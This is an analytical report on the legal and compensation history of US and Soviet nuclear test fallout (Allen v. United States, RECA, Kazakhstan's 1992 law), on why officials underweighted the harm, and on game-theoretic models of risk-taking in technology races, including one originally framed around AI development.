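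Weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled in a case about aircraft inspections that the government was immune if a decision involved policy judgment, whatever the rank of the official who made it. Three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit applied this rule in *Allen v. United States* (1987) and reversed Jenkins on all nine claims. They reasoned that Congress had told the AEC to protect public health but had let it decide how. The AEC had approved safety and information plans for the tests, and the residents could not show that anyone had broken a specific requirement in them. The court said the residents' argument that the government could have made better plans was "probably correct" but not enough.

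The AEC thus benefited in court from having asked so little of its staff. The residents might have been able to sue if it had ordered monitors to measure iodine in local milk and they had failed to do so, but the plans did not require milk tests, so the government was immune. There is no evidence that officials left rules out for this reason. Still, under this doctrine an agency takes on more legal risk by writing strict safety rules than by writing vague ones.

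The appeals court ruled that the government was immune, so it did not decide whether the AEC had breached a duty to the residents or whether fallout had caused their cancers. It said that government deliberations had "expressly balanced public safety" against national necessity, which is hard to reconcile with the commissioners' discussion in February 1955, when they talked at length about delay and public anger but did not estimate anyone's dose. Proof that the commissioners had failed to weigh the risk would not have helped the residents. The court quoted with approval an earlier ruling that the government is immune even when a policymaker negligently fails to consider a risk.

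Judge Monroe McKay reluctantly agreed with the result. He wrote that "the king can do no wrong" still applied to all but the most trivial federal failures. He saw ample evidence for Jenkins's finding that the safety program had fallen short of the best scientific knowledge of the time. The failures he listed included the decision not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern". He also thought the evidence fully supported the finding that such failures had caused suffering and death from cancer among many of the plaintiffs. But only Congress could change the law or pay the victims, who had "borne alone the costs of the AEC's choices".

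In his opinion, McKay came closer than any other appeals judge in the case to saying that the government had wrongfully harmed the downwinders, but the ruling it accompanied gave them nothing. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 1988. The ranchers who had sued over their sheep had lost their last appeal two years earlier.

### What veterans had to prove

Atomic veterans had even less chance in court because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members could not sue the government for injuries connected with their service. They could apply to the VA for disability benefits, but they had to link an illness to radiation they had received decades earlier.

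The Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*, the Clinton administration's response to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, compares two laws that Congress passed to help veterans of nuclear tests. Under the Veterans' Dioxin and Radiation Exposure Compensation Standards Act of 1984, the VA considers the type of disease and the veteran's estimated dose, then uses tables to judge whether radiation probably caused the illness. Under the Radiation-Exposed Veterans Compensation Act of 1988, a veteran who took part in a test and later develops a listed disease qualifies without having to show a dose.

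The difference matters because very few veterans could pass a test based on dose. The chance that radiation caused a particular fatal cancer is roughly

added risk ÷ (added risk + ordinary risk)

About 48,000 of the 220,000 American participants (21.8 percent) would die of cancer even without radiation from the tests. ACHRE estimated that each rem of exposure adds 8 cancer deaths per 10,000 people.

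| Dose | Who received it | Added risk | Chance that radiation caused a fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 rem | Average participant, by badge readings | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 4 rem | Someone always outdoors in St. George after Harry | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 24 rem | Average volunteer officer in 1953 | 1.9% | 8% |
| 270 rem | No known group of American test troops | 22% | 50% |

The VA normally pays if military service is at least as likely as not to have caused a disease. By this calculation, a veteran would need a dose of about 270 rem to qualify, enough to cause radiation sickness. The VA's actual tables vary by type of cancer and other factors, and the dose needed is lower for leukemia. But most recorded doses were so small that nearly everyone would fall short even under generous tables.

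By the time of the Clinton administration's response, the government had spent more on reconstructing veterans' radiation doses than on compensating them. The Department of Energy explained that most of the reconstructed doses were too low to raise the risk of disease significantly, and argued that veterans deserved full information about their exposure. That argument is fair where good records exist, but many men had never worn a radiation badge, and some of them waited years for an estimate that made refusal of compensation almost certain.

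The 1988 law avoids this problem by also paying many veterans whose cancers had nothing to do with radiation. The Department of Energy acknowledged this but said the approach was simple and gave claimants as much benefit of the doubt as possible.

### The 1990 act and what it admitted

On October 15, 1990, Congress enacted the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA), giving downwinders the relief that McKay had said only Congress could provide. The act pays a fixed sum to people with certain diseases. The Department of Justice, which runs the program, says claimants do not have to prove that radiation caused their disease. They need a diagnosis and evidence that they were in a covered area for long enough.

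In the act, Congress said that the government should "recognize and assume responsibility for the harm" and apologized to the victims and their families for their hardships. It admitted that the country had put people at greater risk without their agreement, for the sake of national security. It did not say that any official had broken the law or acted negligently, and program administrators do not consider whether anyone did.

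The Department of Justice's own wording is less clear. *Justice Department Surpasses $1B In Awards Under Reauthorized Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2026) calls the payments both "compassionate compensation", which suggests a gift, and "partial restitution", which suggests a debt.

President Clinton made a more direct admission five years after the act, but it concerned radiation experiments rather than nuclear tests. He had set up ACHRE in January 1994 after a newspaper identified hospital patients whom government-sponsored doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s. When the committee delivered its report in October 1995, Clinton offered "a sincere apology" to the subjects of the experiments, their families and their communities. He said the government had failed in its duty to tell the truth and protect its citizens.

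ACHRE had concluded that the bomb tests "were not themselves experiments involving human subjects", although researchers had carried out some experiments at them. Clinton's apology therefore covered men such as the volunteer officers, but not ordinary troops in the trenches or families in St. George. ACHRE did fault the government for not creating or maintaining adequate exposure records, a failure that affected all the troops. It recommended that the government update the tables used to judge veterans' claims and consider whether it was spending too much on dose reconstruction. The administration agreed to update the tables but defended the spending.

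### Who qualifies now

Congress has expanded RECA several times. These are the current rules, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026).

| Group | Place and time | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | Utah, Idaho, New Mexico and parts of Arizona and Nevada, for a year between January 21, 1951, and November 6, 1962, or for all of June 30 to July 31, 1962 | $100,000 |
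| Downwinders of Trinity | New Mexico, for a year between September 24, 1944, and November 6, 1962 | $100,000 |
| Participants in tests | At an American open-air test, or on related duty up to six months after a test period | $100,000 |
| Uranium workers | Eleven states, normally for a year between 1942 and 1990 | $100,000 |
| People near wartime bomb project waste | Listed zip codes in four states, for two years after January 1, 1949 | At least $50,000, or $25,000 to survivors |

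Downwinders and test participants qualify for payment only if they had leukemia or one of about eighteen other cancers. Leukemia must have begun at least two years after the first exposure, and the other cancers at least five years after. If the person has died, the payment goes to a surviving spouse, or else to children, parents, grandchildren or grandparents, in that order. If none are alive, the government pays nothing. It also deducts from the payment any money from lawsuits or VA benefits for the same illness.

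Eligibility under these rules depends more on when and where people lived than on how much fallout reached them. Someone who lived in Utah only in 1959 and 1960 can qualify, although there were no open-air tests in Nevada during those years. A family that moved to St. George in March 1953 and left that fall does not qualify, even if its baby drank local milk after the Harry test. A resident of Troy, New York, where rain brought down fallout in April 1953, has no claim as a downwinder. These results are unfair, but a program based on individual doses would have to estimate how much local milk each child drank seventy years ago.

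The government has approved 5,837 claims from test participants, about 55 times the 106 cancer deaths ACHRE expected among the troops. The two counts are not directly comparable, because some participants were civilians and some survived their cancers, but radiation cannot have caused more than a small share of these illnesses. The payments total about $429 million, or roughly $4 million for each expected death, which is not trivial compared with the estimated harm. Most of the money has gone to people whom radiation probably did not harm, because nobody can tell which illnesses it caused.

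Many participants still failed to qualify. Before the 2025 changes, the Department of Justice had approved 59 percent of participants' decided claims and 83.7 percent of downwinders', according to its *Awards to Date 08/28/2026* (2026). Since claimants did not have to prove cause, the main reasons for refusal must have been the disease, the person's presence or the paperwork. Veterans may have found it harder to document their presence because the military's records of participants were poor.

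### Lapse, revival and backlog

RECA nearly ended in 2024. On March 7, the Senate voted 69 to 30 to extend and expand it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but the House did not take up the bill. Kiefer (2024) argued in *Time is running out to recognize, compensate aging atomic veterans* that many veterans relied on the program because the VA was so slow to provide benefits. The Department of Justice stopped accepting new claims on June 10.

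Congress revived the program on July 4, 2025, in a large tax and spending law. The law added New Mexico, Idaho, the rest of Utah and more of Arizona to the downwinder areas, and created the category for people living near radioactive waste. It also raised payments to $100,000. Downwinders had received $50,000 and test participants up to $75,000, according to *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*, a clinic's guide to the changes. The payments do not rise with inflation. Consumer prices in 2025 were about two and a half times what they were in 1990, when the program began, so $100,000 bought less than $50,000 had then.

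By November 17, 2026, people had filed more than 67,000 claims under the revived law, and the Department of Justice had approved more than 14,000, worth over $1 billion. Some of this money was for people who had lived near waste from the wartime bomb project, not for harm from the tests. These people accounted for more than half of the new approvals in late August. A soldier who was 20 at the first Desert Rock exercise would now be 95, and only 204 of the new claims came from test participants or their survivors, compared with 26,531 from downwinders.

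The backlog is growing. Between August 28 and November 17, the department received at least 15,000 claims and approved about 4,300. At that pace, it would need until the second half of 2029 to approve the remaining claims, which number roughly 53,000. Nearly all of these must still be waiting for a decision, since the department had rejected only 46 by late August. The deadline for new claims is December 31, 2027, and the trust fund that pays them expires a year later, according to the Office of Rep. James Moylan's *RECRA 2026 FAQs* (2026). By law, a complete application is automatically approved if the department does not decide it within 12 months.

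On August 17, 2026, James Moylan, Guam's delegate to the House, introduced H.R. 10115 to expand RECA again. The bill would raise payments to $150,000, cover some medical costs, add Guam, Montana, Colorado and the rest of Arizona and Nevada, and extend the claims deadline to 2042 (Obee, *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here*, 2026). It would also cover veterans who cleaned up radioactive debris at Enewetak in the 1970s. Applicants could use sworn statements where government records are missing. *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (Exchange Monitor, 2026) describes this as especially important for rural and tribal communities.

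The bill's prospects are poor. AIP's tracker page, *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on it beyond its introduction. Nine Democrats and two Republicans sponsored it, but both Republicans are delegates from Pacific territories, who cannot vote on final passage in the House. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

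### Kazakhstan closes the site

People living near Semipalatinsk could not sue the Soviet government or appeal to a freely elected legislature, so public protest had to come first. In February 1989, radioactive gas escaped from an underground test. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was running for the new Soviet legislature, told television viewers about the leak and invited them to a meeting. Thousands came to the writers' union in Almaty on February 28 and founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named in solidarity with people near the American test site.

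The movement held mass rallies and collected more than a million signatures. The Soviet government canceled many of the tests planned for 1989 and carried out its last test at Semipalatinsk that October. On August 29, 1991, exactly 42 years after the first Soviet explosion, Kazakhstan's president Nursultan Nazarbayev closed the site by decree. The movement had made further tests politically difficult, but Nazarbayev was probably able to close the site when he did because a failed coup in Moscow had badly weakened the Soviet government the week before.

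On December 18, 1992, a year after independence, Kazakhstan passed a law to compensate people who had suffered from the tests. The law divided the affected land into zones by estimated dose. The worst zone included places where residents had received more than 100 rem, while the minimum-risk zone began at 0.1 rem. People who could show they had lived in a zone received a certificate and could claim a one-time payment based on the zone and how long they had lived there. Other benefits included extra paid leave and supplements to wages or pensions.

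Like RECA, Kazakhstan's law did not require people to prove that radiation had made them ill, but it also covered people who were not ill. With more than a million people potentially eligible and the economy collapsing after independence, Kazakhstan could afford only small sums for each person, and inflation quickly reduced their value. Residents still complain that the payments are tiny, that proof of past residence is hard to find and that the benefits do little to cover the cost of serious illness. American downwinders receive far more money, but only if they develop a listed cancer.

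Kazakhstan's government promised by law to help the victims, but this was not an admission of fault, because it had not chosen to hold the tests. Russia has acknowledged the harm more narrowly. In December 1991 it extended the benefits given to people affected by the Chernobyl accident to veterans of special-risk units, including men who had taken part in nuclear tests and exercises. A law of January 2002 provides benefits to Russian citizens who lived in listed settlements between 1949 and 1963 and whose estimated total dose from the Semipalatinsk tests exceeded 5 rem, with greater benefits for those above 25 rem.

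Russia's 2002 law recognizes that fallout from Semipalatinsk reached people in dangerous amounts, but it mainly helps residents of Russia's Altai region, across the border from the test site. Russia has not compensated Kazakhstan's citizens, so people in Dolon depend on Kazakhstan for compensation, although it was not an independent state when the Soviet Union exposed them.

### Forty to eighty years late

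The table measures each delay from the exposure to the law that first offered payment without proof of cause. Actual payments came later.

| People | Exposure | Law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops at the first Desert Rock exercise | November 1951 | May 1988 | 36 years |
| Residents of St. George | May 1953 | October 1990 | 37 years |
| Residents of Dolon | August 1949 | December 1992 | 43 years |
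| Downwinders in Idaho | From January 1951 | July 2025 | 74 years |
| New Mexicans near Trinity | July 1945 | July 2025 | Almost 80 years |

Some delay was unavoidable because most cancers take at least ten years to appear. But leukemia appears sooner, and the VA had been preparing for claims since 1947. A program that began paying in the early 1960s would have reached many victims while they were ill, whereas RECA often paid their widows and children.

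Delay also made compensation cheaper for the government. At an interest rate 3 percent above inflation, a dollar set aside at the time of exposure would cover about three dollars of compensation after 37 years and more than ten after 80. Even if the commissioners in 1953 had known for certain that the government would one day pay, the cost would have looked small compared with a week's delay in testing. It would also have come out of a future government's budget, not the AEC's.

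## Was rivalry the reason the harm was underweighted?

Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains well why American officials tested so often and resisted delay. It does less to explain why they did not check milk, hand out enough film badges or tell families what to do, since none of these precautions would have delayed a test. The evidence suggests that those failures had more to do with fear of losing public support, harm that nobody could trace to the tests or claim compensation for, and an agency that supervised its own tests.

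### What each explanation predicts

Historians and officials have offered at least eight explanations for why the states gave the harm little weight. Several could be true at once, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where they predict different outcomes.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Rivalry | Officials accept more risk when time seems short |
| Ignorance | Precautions follow soon after the science |
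| Military norms | Officers do not record doses they consider small |
| Secrecy | Nobody outside the program gets a warning |
| Convenience for the laboratories | Officials run tests they could do without |
| Low political standing of those exposed | Officials protect only people with influence |
| One agency promoting and policing the tests | Other bodies act on dangers that the agency leaves alone |
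| Freedom from liability | Officials take more care over harm they may have to pay for |

In *Better Dead than Red, or Not?*, Fazzi (2024) argues that the arms race made public health secondary to national security. In Fazzi's account, the AEC took radiation seriously for only a short time. Its medical advisers called for "urgent and extensive" research in 1947, and within a year or so the agency had sponsored 210 reports on biology and medicine. After the first Soviet test in 1949, the agency turned its attention to the hydrogen bomb, and scientists who warned about fallout risked looking disloyal.

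The dates only partly support this argument. Several of Fazzi's examples of officials playing down radiation predate the Soviet test. Shields Warren said in 1946 that the bombs dropped on Japan had left "no residual effect of any significance" on survivors. In 1948 Strauss urged doctors to help overcome "prejudice" against atomic work, although the wider Cold War had begun by then. The Army also gave no warning to people near the Trinity test in 1945, when no other country had the bomb.

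### The rush of 1958

Better evidence for the effect of urgency comes from 1958, when officials expected testing to stop. *Notes from USAEC Meetings*, an unsigned summary of the commission's minutes, records that in January Chairman Strauss was worried about the number of explosions planned for Hardtack, that year's Pacific test series, and recalled that Eisenhower had asked the AEC to cut some. By June 12 he thought a moratorium likely and wanted to carry out every test the laboratories considered important, "without regard to the total number".

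The commissioners accepted more fallout because testing soon had become more valuable since January, although the danger from each test had not changed. Libby calculated that the approved tests would put about 8 megatons' worth of fission products into the air, and that the additions would raise this to 8.4. The notes contain no estimate of the resulting doses or deaths.

Later figures allow a rough estimate. In *Health Aspects of Nuclear Weapons Testing*, Dunning (1964) put the average American's dose from all countries' tests at 0.11 R over 30 years, from about 161 megatons of fission products spread worldwide. At that ratio, the extra 0.4 megatons would add about 0.0003 R per person. Among 175 million Americans, that would cause roughly 40 deaths if risk remains proportional to dose at such low levels, which nobody has been able to show.

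Some officials disliked the hurry. Libby asked that the minutes not record him as approving the extra tests, because he thought the laboratories should first analyze the data they had. General Alfred Starbird, the AEC's director of military application, worried in May that the country was "accelerating too many weapons tests" to meet a September deadline. The Defense Department was also planning to explode nuclear antiaircraft weapons at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida before the deadline. The AEC did not want another test site but agreed not to object as long as it bore no responsibility. The Florida tests never took place.

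The AEC carried out 37 explosions in Nevada between September 12 and October 30, according to the Defense Nuclear Agency. Nineteen were weapons tests and 18 were safety experiments, which checked whether an accident could set off a nuclear explosion. Most of the explosions were small, but the AEC was firing about three every four days, compared with eleven in about eleven weeks in the spring of 1953.

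On the last night, Starbird twice postponed a test of a warhead for the Polaris submarine missile because the weather might have carried a damaging blast wave to Las Vegas. He considered the weapon important and had only a few hours left to test it, but he would not risk breaking windows in the city. The AEC had already paid about $50,000 for blast damage from earlier tests. He then canceled the test because talks with the Soviet Union were due to open in Geneva that morning.

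### A delay the commissioners accepted

In the same spring, the commissioners agreed to a longer delay than the one they had rejected in February 1955. In 1955, they had kept two large bombs in Nevada instead of taking perhaps 60 to 90 days to move them to the Pacific. This time, the military wanted to explode a warhead about 250,000 feet (76 kilometers) above the Marshall Islands on April 16, 1958. Experts estimated that the flash could burn the eyes of anyone within 350 miles, an area with 2,000 to 4,000 inhabitants.

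Starbird wanted to keep to the schedule. He said that only the largest available warhead would give the information the country's defense required, and that moving the test to Johnston Island, far to the northeast, would take another five or six months. Strauss questioned the urgency, since the commission had not known of this need six months earlier, and said he could not support holding the test near inhabited atolls. Libby, who had opposed moving the Nevada bombs, also favored Johnston Island. The Defense Department reluctantly agreed. Eisenhower approved the change on April 7, and the bomb exploded on August 1.

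The islanders had no vote in American elections and little influence in Washington, so low political standing cannot fully explain how officials treated the people of southern Utah. Rivalry did not rule out a long delay either. The type of injury seems to have mattered more. Burned eyes appear at once and have an obvious cause, so they could threaten a test series in a way that a thyroid cancer in Utah ten years later could not. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed with the AEC that an incident involving the islanders could threaten the rest of the series.

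The two decisions are not perfectly comparable. Injuring the eyes of hundreds of people would be a greater harm than the roughly one death that another risky test near St. George might have been expected to cause, so someone who counted all harm in full might also have moved one test and not the other. But in 1958 the commissioners had an estimate of the distance and the number of people in danger, which they had neither been given nor asked for in 1955.

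### Film makers and milk drinkers

The AEC did regularly warn one group, film manufacturers, about Nevada fallout. After snow brought radioactive dust down on Rochester, New York, in January 1951, Kodak threatened to sue, according to Deseret News' *Film manufacturers told of '50s fallout while public was not*. The AEC agreed to tell the company about future tests.

*Cooperation with the Photographic Industry* (Eisenbud, 1954), a memo by the head of the AEC's New York laboratory, describes how the laboratory warned photographic manufacturers about fallout. In the spring of 1953, his staff spoke with the Weather Bureau and the manufacturers' association every day, including weekends, for several days after each explosion. These explosions included Harry, the test that contaminated St. George. The staff passed on the cloud's predicted path and the probable fallout areas. They also sent secret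 information to a committee of industry experts with security clearances.

Dairy farmers got no such forecasts, although the rivalry with the Soviet Union was the same for them as for Kodak. Warning film makers did not delay any test, and secrecy did not stop officials from sharing what they knew. Kodak, however, could prove its losses, which it put at $276,701 since the beginning of 1951, and it could act on a warning without alarming anyone. This supports the liability explanation, that officials took more trouble over damage when a company might make them pay for it.

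Radiation fogs film at levels far below those that would worry a doctor, so the warning to Kodak did not imply a health risk, and it does not show that officials knowingly let children drink dangerous milk. In 1953 few scientists had thought carefully about iodine from test fallout getting into milk.

By the later Nevada tests, ignorance was a weaker excuse. Blumenthal, Commoner and colleagues (1963), scientists and physicians from the St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, told a congressional subcommittee that the AEC could have worked out the danger by 1954 from its own gamma readings and existing science. They calculated that if radiation on a pasture measured 0.087 R an hour twelve hours after a test, a person who stayed outdoors there would receive 3.9 R in a year, exactly the AEC's limit. But a small child who drank milk from a cow on that pasture could receive 175 to 1,200 rads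 to the thyroid, or 5 to 40 times the annual limit for radiation workers.

The 1954 date may partly reflect hindsight, but the Windscale fire in October 1957 made the danger hard to miss, because British authorities had to throw away contaminated milk. The AEC held its hurried Nevada series a year later. Blumenthal and colleagues knew of no official warning about milk until the summer of 1962. Ignorance is therefore a much better explanation for the silence after the Harry test than for the silence in 1958.

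### Who acted, and who set the limits

Utah's health authorities, which had no part in the testing program, finally acted in 1962 by diverting milk from the market. They had better information than anyone had in 1953, because monitors were now measuring iodine in milk, but the AEC had that information too.

In June 1962 the AEC was preparing for Small Boy, one of its last open-air tests in Nevada. The commissioners considered two exposure limits for people outside the site, the old one of 3.9 rem a year and a newer one of 0.5 rem, which a federal council had recommended for the public in normal peacetime conditions. *Notes from USAEC Meetings* records that they told the test director to make every effort to stay under 0.5 rem, but allowed him to go up to 3.9 if the lower figure was not feasible. Because the AEC both ran the tests and set the limits, it could choose the limit that let it proceed.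 *Notes from USAEC Meetings* also states that the commissioners almost never dealt with the details of test operations between 1958 and 1962.

The earlier disputes over soldiers and sailors fit this explanation. When the military wanted troops closer, Warren, who worked for the AEC, could only object, while the Navy's medical bureau had the power to refuse a risky exercise. Separate health officials were not enough without that power. Soviet health ministry doctors examined villagers near Semipalatinsk for years but could not stop a test.

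### Britain and France

Britain and France also exposed people to fallout, although neither competed with the Soviet Union as closely as the United States did. Britain exploded its first bomb off the coast of Western Australia in October 1952. It wanted a deterrent of its own and influence in Washington, but had no hope of matching either superpower's arsenal.

British experts had urged a stricter weekly radiation limit than the AEC would accept for Nevada. Yet an Australian royal commission concluded in 1985 that Britain had fired a bomb in October 1953 at Emu Field, South Australia, in winds that a study had shown would produce unacceptable fallout. It also found that the firing criteria had taken no account of people living downwind, many of them Aboriginal. In 1957 and 1958 Britain hurried to test a hydrogen bomb before a ban could stop it, and the AEC was hurrying too.

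Rivalry alone explains France's testing less easily. France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960, when the other three nuclear powers had paused their tests. From 1961 it tested underground there. In 1966, after Algeria had become independent, France moved its tests to French Polynesia and resumed testing in the open air. It had not signed the 1963 treaty, and it carried out more than 40 such tests there until 1974, even though its engineers had already shown that they could test underground.

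France was in a hurry to get a hydrogen bomb, but its leaders knew they would remain far behind the United States and the Soviet Union. Geography fits the two cases better than how close the race was. Both governments tested nuclear weapons outside their European homelands, in places where most of the people at risk had little say in the capital, as the Soviet Union did in Kazakhstan. Political standing helps explain where governments tested, although the Marshall Islanders' weak standing did not stop American officials from protecting their eyes.

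### What moving underground cost

The United States and the Soviet Union kept competing after the 1963 treaty, and the United States carried out roughly 700 more tests underground. Senator Harry Reid of Nevada argued that it could have tested underground "from the outset" (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Testing at Nevada Test Site, 1950-60*, 1998, record of a 1997 hearing). Reid was using the point to oppose a nuclear waste site in his state. He also believed that well-meaning officials had convinced themselves the risk was negligible.

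"From the outset" goes too far, because the AEC did not carry out its first fully contained underground explosion, the small Rainier test, until September 1957. But the method became affordable soon afterward. Starbird said in May 1958 that underground tests cost more than surface tests in Nevada, while another official, Burrows, thought they would cost less than testing at Enewetak. In July 1959 the staff estimated that they could carry out 14 underground tests in about eleven months for $50 million, or about $3.6 million each. The AEC's basic budget for weapons tests had been $45 million the year before, and its whole weapons budget was around $500 million.

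There were also technical objections to underground testing. Starbird warned in April 1958 that it could not do everything open-air testing did. Some underground tests also leaked. Blumenthal and colleagues counted at least seven that had, and calculated that fallout from one of them, Gnome, could have given children near Carlsbad, New Mexico, thyroid doses of up to 55 rads.

Libby pushed harder than any other commissioner for underground testing, but protecting downwinders was largely a side effect. His arguments in the notes are mostly about continuing the weapons program, since he expected a treaty that might leave Nevada's tunnels as the only place the country could test.

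The move underground is therefore weak evidence that officials had a safer choice in 1953, but fairly strong evidence that they had one by 1959. Even then, underground testing was slow. At a rate of 14 tests in eleven months, the AEC could not have carried out the 37 explosions it fit into seven weeks in 1958, so the rush that year worked against the safer method. The treaty removed much of the pressure because it also bound the Soviet Union, so neither side had to fall behind by giving up open-air tests.

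Some tests were also less necessary than talk of national survival implied. In April 1959 John McCone, Strauss's successor, asked officials to distinguish essential tests from desirable ones. The Defense Department had requested a 20-kiloton weapon with a yield accurate to within 2 kilotons, which would take several test explosions, but the laboratories could already develop one accurate to within 5 kilotons without testing. In November 1960 Starbird said the laboratories could also make a safe and reliable warhead for the Minuteman missile without testing if they worked on two designs, at roughly double the cost.

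By then designers knew far more than they had in 1953, so these remarks do not show that the early tests were optional. The introduction to a history of the period by Ogle, who helped run the tests, calls the return to testing after the three-year pause "technically agonizing" and very costly. But testing was partly a way to save money and get a neater design. The commissioners had not made McCone's distinction when they discussed whether to wait in 1955.

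### The case for the officials

Hacker's *Elements of Controversy* is the best-known scholarly defense of the officials. Hacker spent a decade studying the AEC's records and the medical literature, and his publisher summarizes his conclusion as "every precaution was taken".

Much supports a defense of this kind. The officials had lived through one world war and feared another with nuclear weapons on both sides. They discussed safety before every test, and the AEC later counted more than 200 safety delays in Nevada, mostly because of weather, that cost millions of dollars. By Dunning's figures, the highest total dose over the whole period of testing was 13.5 R for any individual near the site and about 6 R for any community. Chet Holifield, a leading member of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, argued in 1963 that ordinary people have no say over the casualties of war either.

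Suppose that a nuclear war would have killed 50 million Americans. Today's central estimates imply about 3,700 thyroid cancer deaths from Nevada fallout and about 100 cancer deaths among the troops. If testing reduced the chance of such a war by 1 in 13,000, it prevented more American deaths, on average, than it caused. An official who sincerely believed that testing prevented war could therefore have given the harm its full weight and still gone ahead, even if testing actually made war more likely.

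This reasoning defends accepting a risk but not failing to measure it, because officials who do not know the size of a harm cannot show that the benefit outweighs it. The AEC in the 1950s had no estimate of thyroid cancers to weigh against the danger of war. Better measurement would not have forced it to stop testing, since even with the estimates available now, someone who believed in deterrence could still have chosen to continue.

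### Precautions that cost almost nothing

The defense is weakest for precautions that would not have interfered with the tests. Washington County, Utah, had a little over 200 births a year, so perhaps 1,000 children under five lived there when fallout from the Harry test came down. At an assumed 25 cents a quart, a month of safe milk for all of them would have cost about $7,500, a small fraction of Kodak's losses. Blumenthal and colleagues cited a British estimate that implies about one thyroid cancer for every 285 children who receive 100 rads. If all 1,000 had received that dose, three or four would have developed the disease. To skip a precaution that cheap, officials had to ignore the harm altogether rather than just undervalue it.

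More film badges would also have been cheap, and they would not have frightened the public or slowed a march, so neither urgency nor public relations explains the shortage of them in 1953. The cause was that the Army did not require units to report one-time exposures, as one would expect from military norms about acceptable danger.

Fear of the public explains the missing milk warnings better than rivalry does. Ball's *Justice Downwind* says the AEC feared that an outcry might shut down its tests. The safety staff in St. George gave up on a proper milk survey because it might start rumors, and both Zuckert and Strauss worried that the AEC could lose the Nevada site after one bad incident. The AEC also could hardly tell parents in advance to buy powdered milk while telling them that fallout was harmless.

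That fear came partly from the rivalry. Losing the site mattered so much because officials believed that the country's survival depended on testing quickly. But the fear outlasted open-air testing, which suggests that rivalry wasn't its only source. In 1965, two years after the treaty, Dunning was still trying to avert a "fallout scare" over health studies in Utah. The AEC still had a program to protect, since it was testing underground in Nevada, but by then it also had to consider its reputation and possible claims. This fits Ball's broader view, which the book's description presents as one of an overzealous agency using its power "in the name of national security".

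The AEC could also have warned people more quietly. Its arrangement with film manufacturers was mostly private, and it could have tried a similar one with the few dairies that supplied St. George. In 1954 its own Advisory Committee on Biology and Medicine even urged it to be open about the risks. The committee wanted fast testing in Nevada, so its members evidently saw no conflict between racing the Soviet Union and telling Americans the truth about fallout.

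## What do models of races predict about the risks a competitor accepts?

Most mathematical models of technology races predict that competitors take more risk when they are closely matched and badly want to win. In the best-known model, a competitor with a big enough lead takes no risk at all. Nuclear testing does not fit that prediction. The US Army exploded the Trinity bomb in 1945 without warning people nearby, even though no other country had the weapon. These models usually assume that a disaster would hurt the people who choose how much risk to take, but the fallout landed on others.

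### How a rival makes a leader cut corners

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They designed it for teams competing to build the first powerful AI, but thought it could apply to any race that gives the winner a large advantage. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is *c* − *s*, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70 percent chance of causing one.

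Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing to that rival. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, a laggard that accepts defeat can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. Cutting corners is worthwhile when

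*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *d*/*e*

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *d*/*e*. If it is any more careful, the laggard gains by overtaking it. If *d* is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also calculated the laggard's choice for a lead of 0.3.

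| Enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0% |

The formula gives the safest stable outcome, in which neither team can gain by changing only its own choice. At an enmity of 0.5, a laggard that is sure to lose has no particular reason to keep its safety at 0.3. If it took no precautions, the leader would have to drop to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster would be 70 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues get a single stable outcome by adding luck to the race. A laggard that might win by chance has to care about its own safety, and as the role of luck shrinks, the outcome approaches the one in the table.

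### More rivals, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the overall risk when each team's capability is random, between zero and some maximum. A higher maximum means skill matters more than cutting corners. With a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
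| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they shrink the leader's average lead over the runner-up, which is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

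Information increases the risk in this example because teams that discover a close rival cut their precautions. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably the faster team wins. In their main example, knowing rivals' capabilities made the race more dangerous than secrecy did only when a team with a speed advantage of 0.1 won at least about 65 percent of the time. In less decisive races, knowing rivals' capabilities was safer because teams that found themselves far apart competed less.

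The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed him. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles, when they themselves had 40. This shows that false information can speed up a race, but not that it leads competitors to build missiles less safely.

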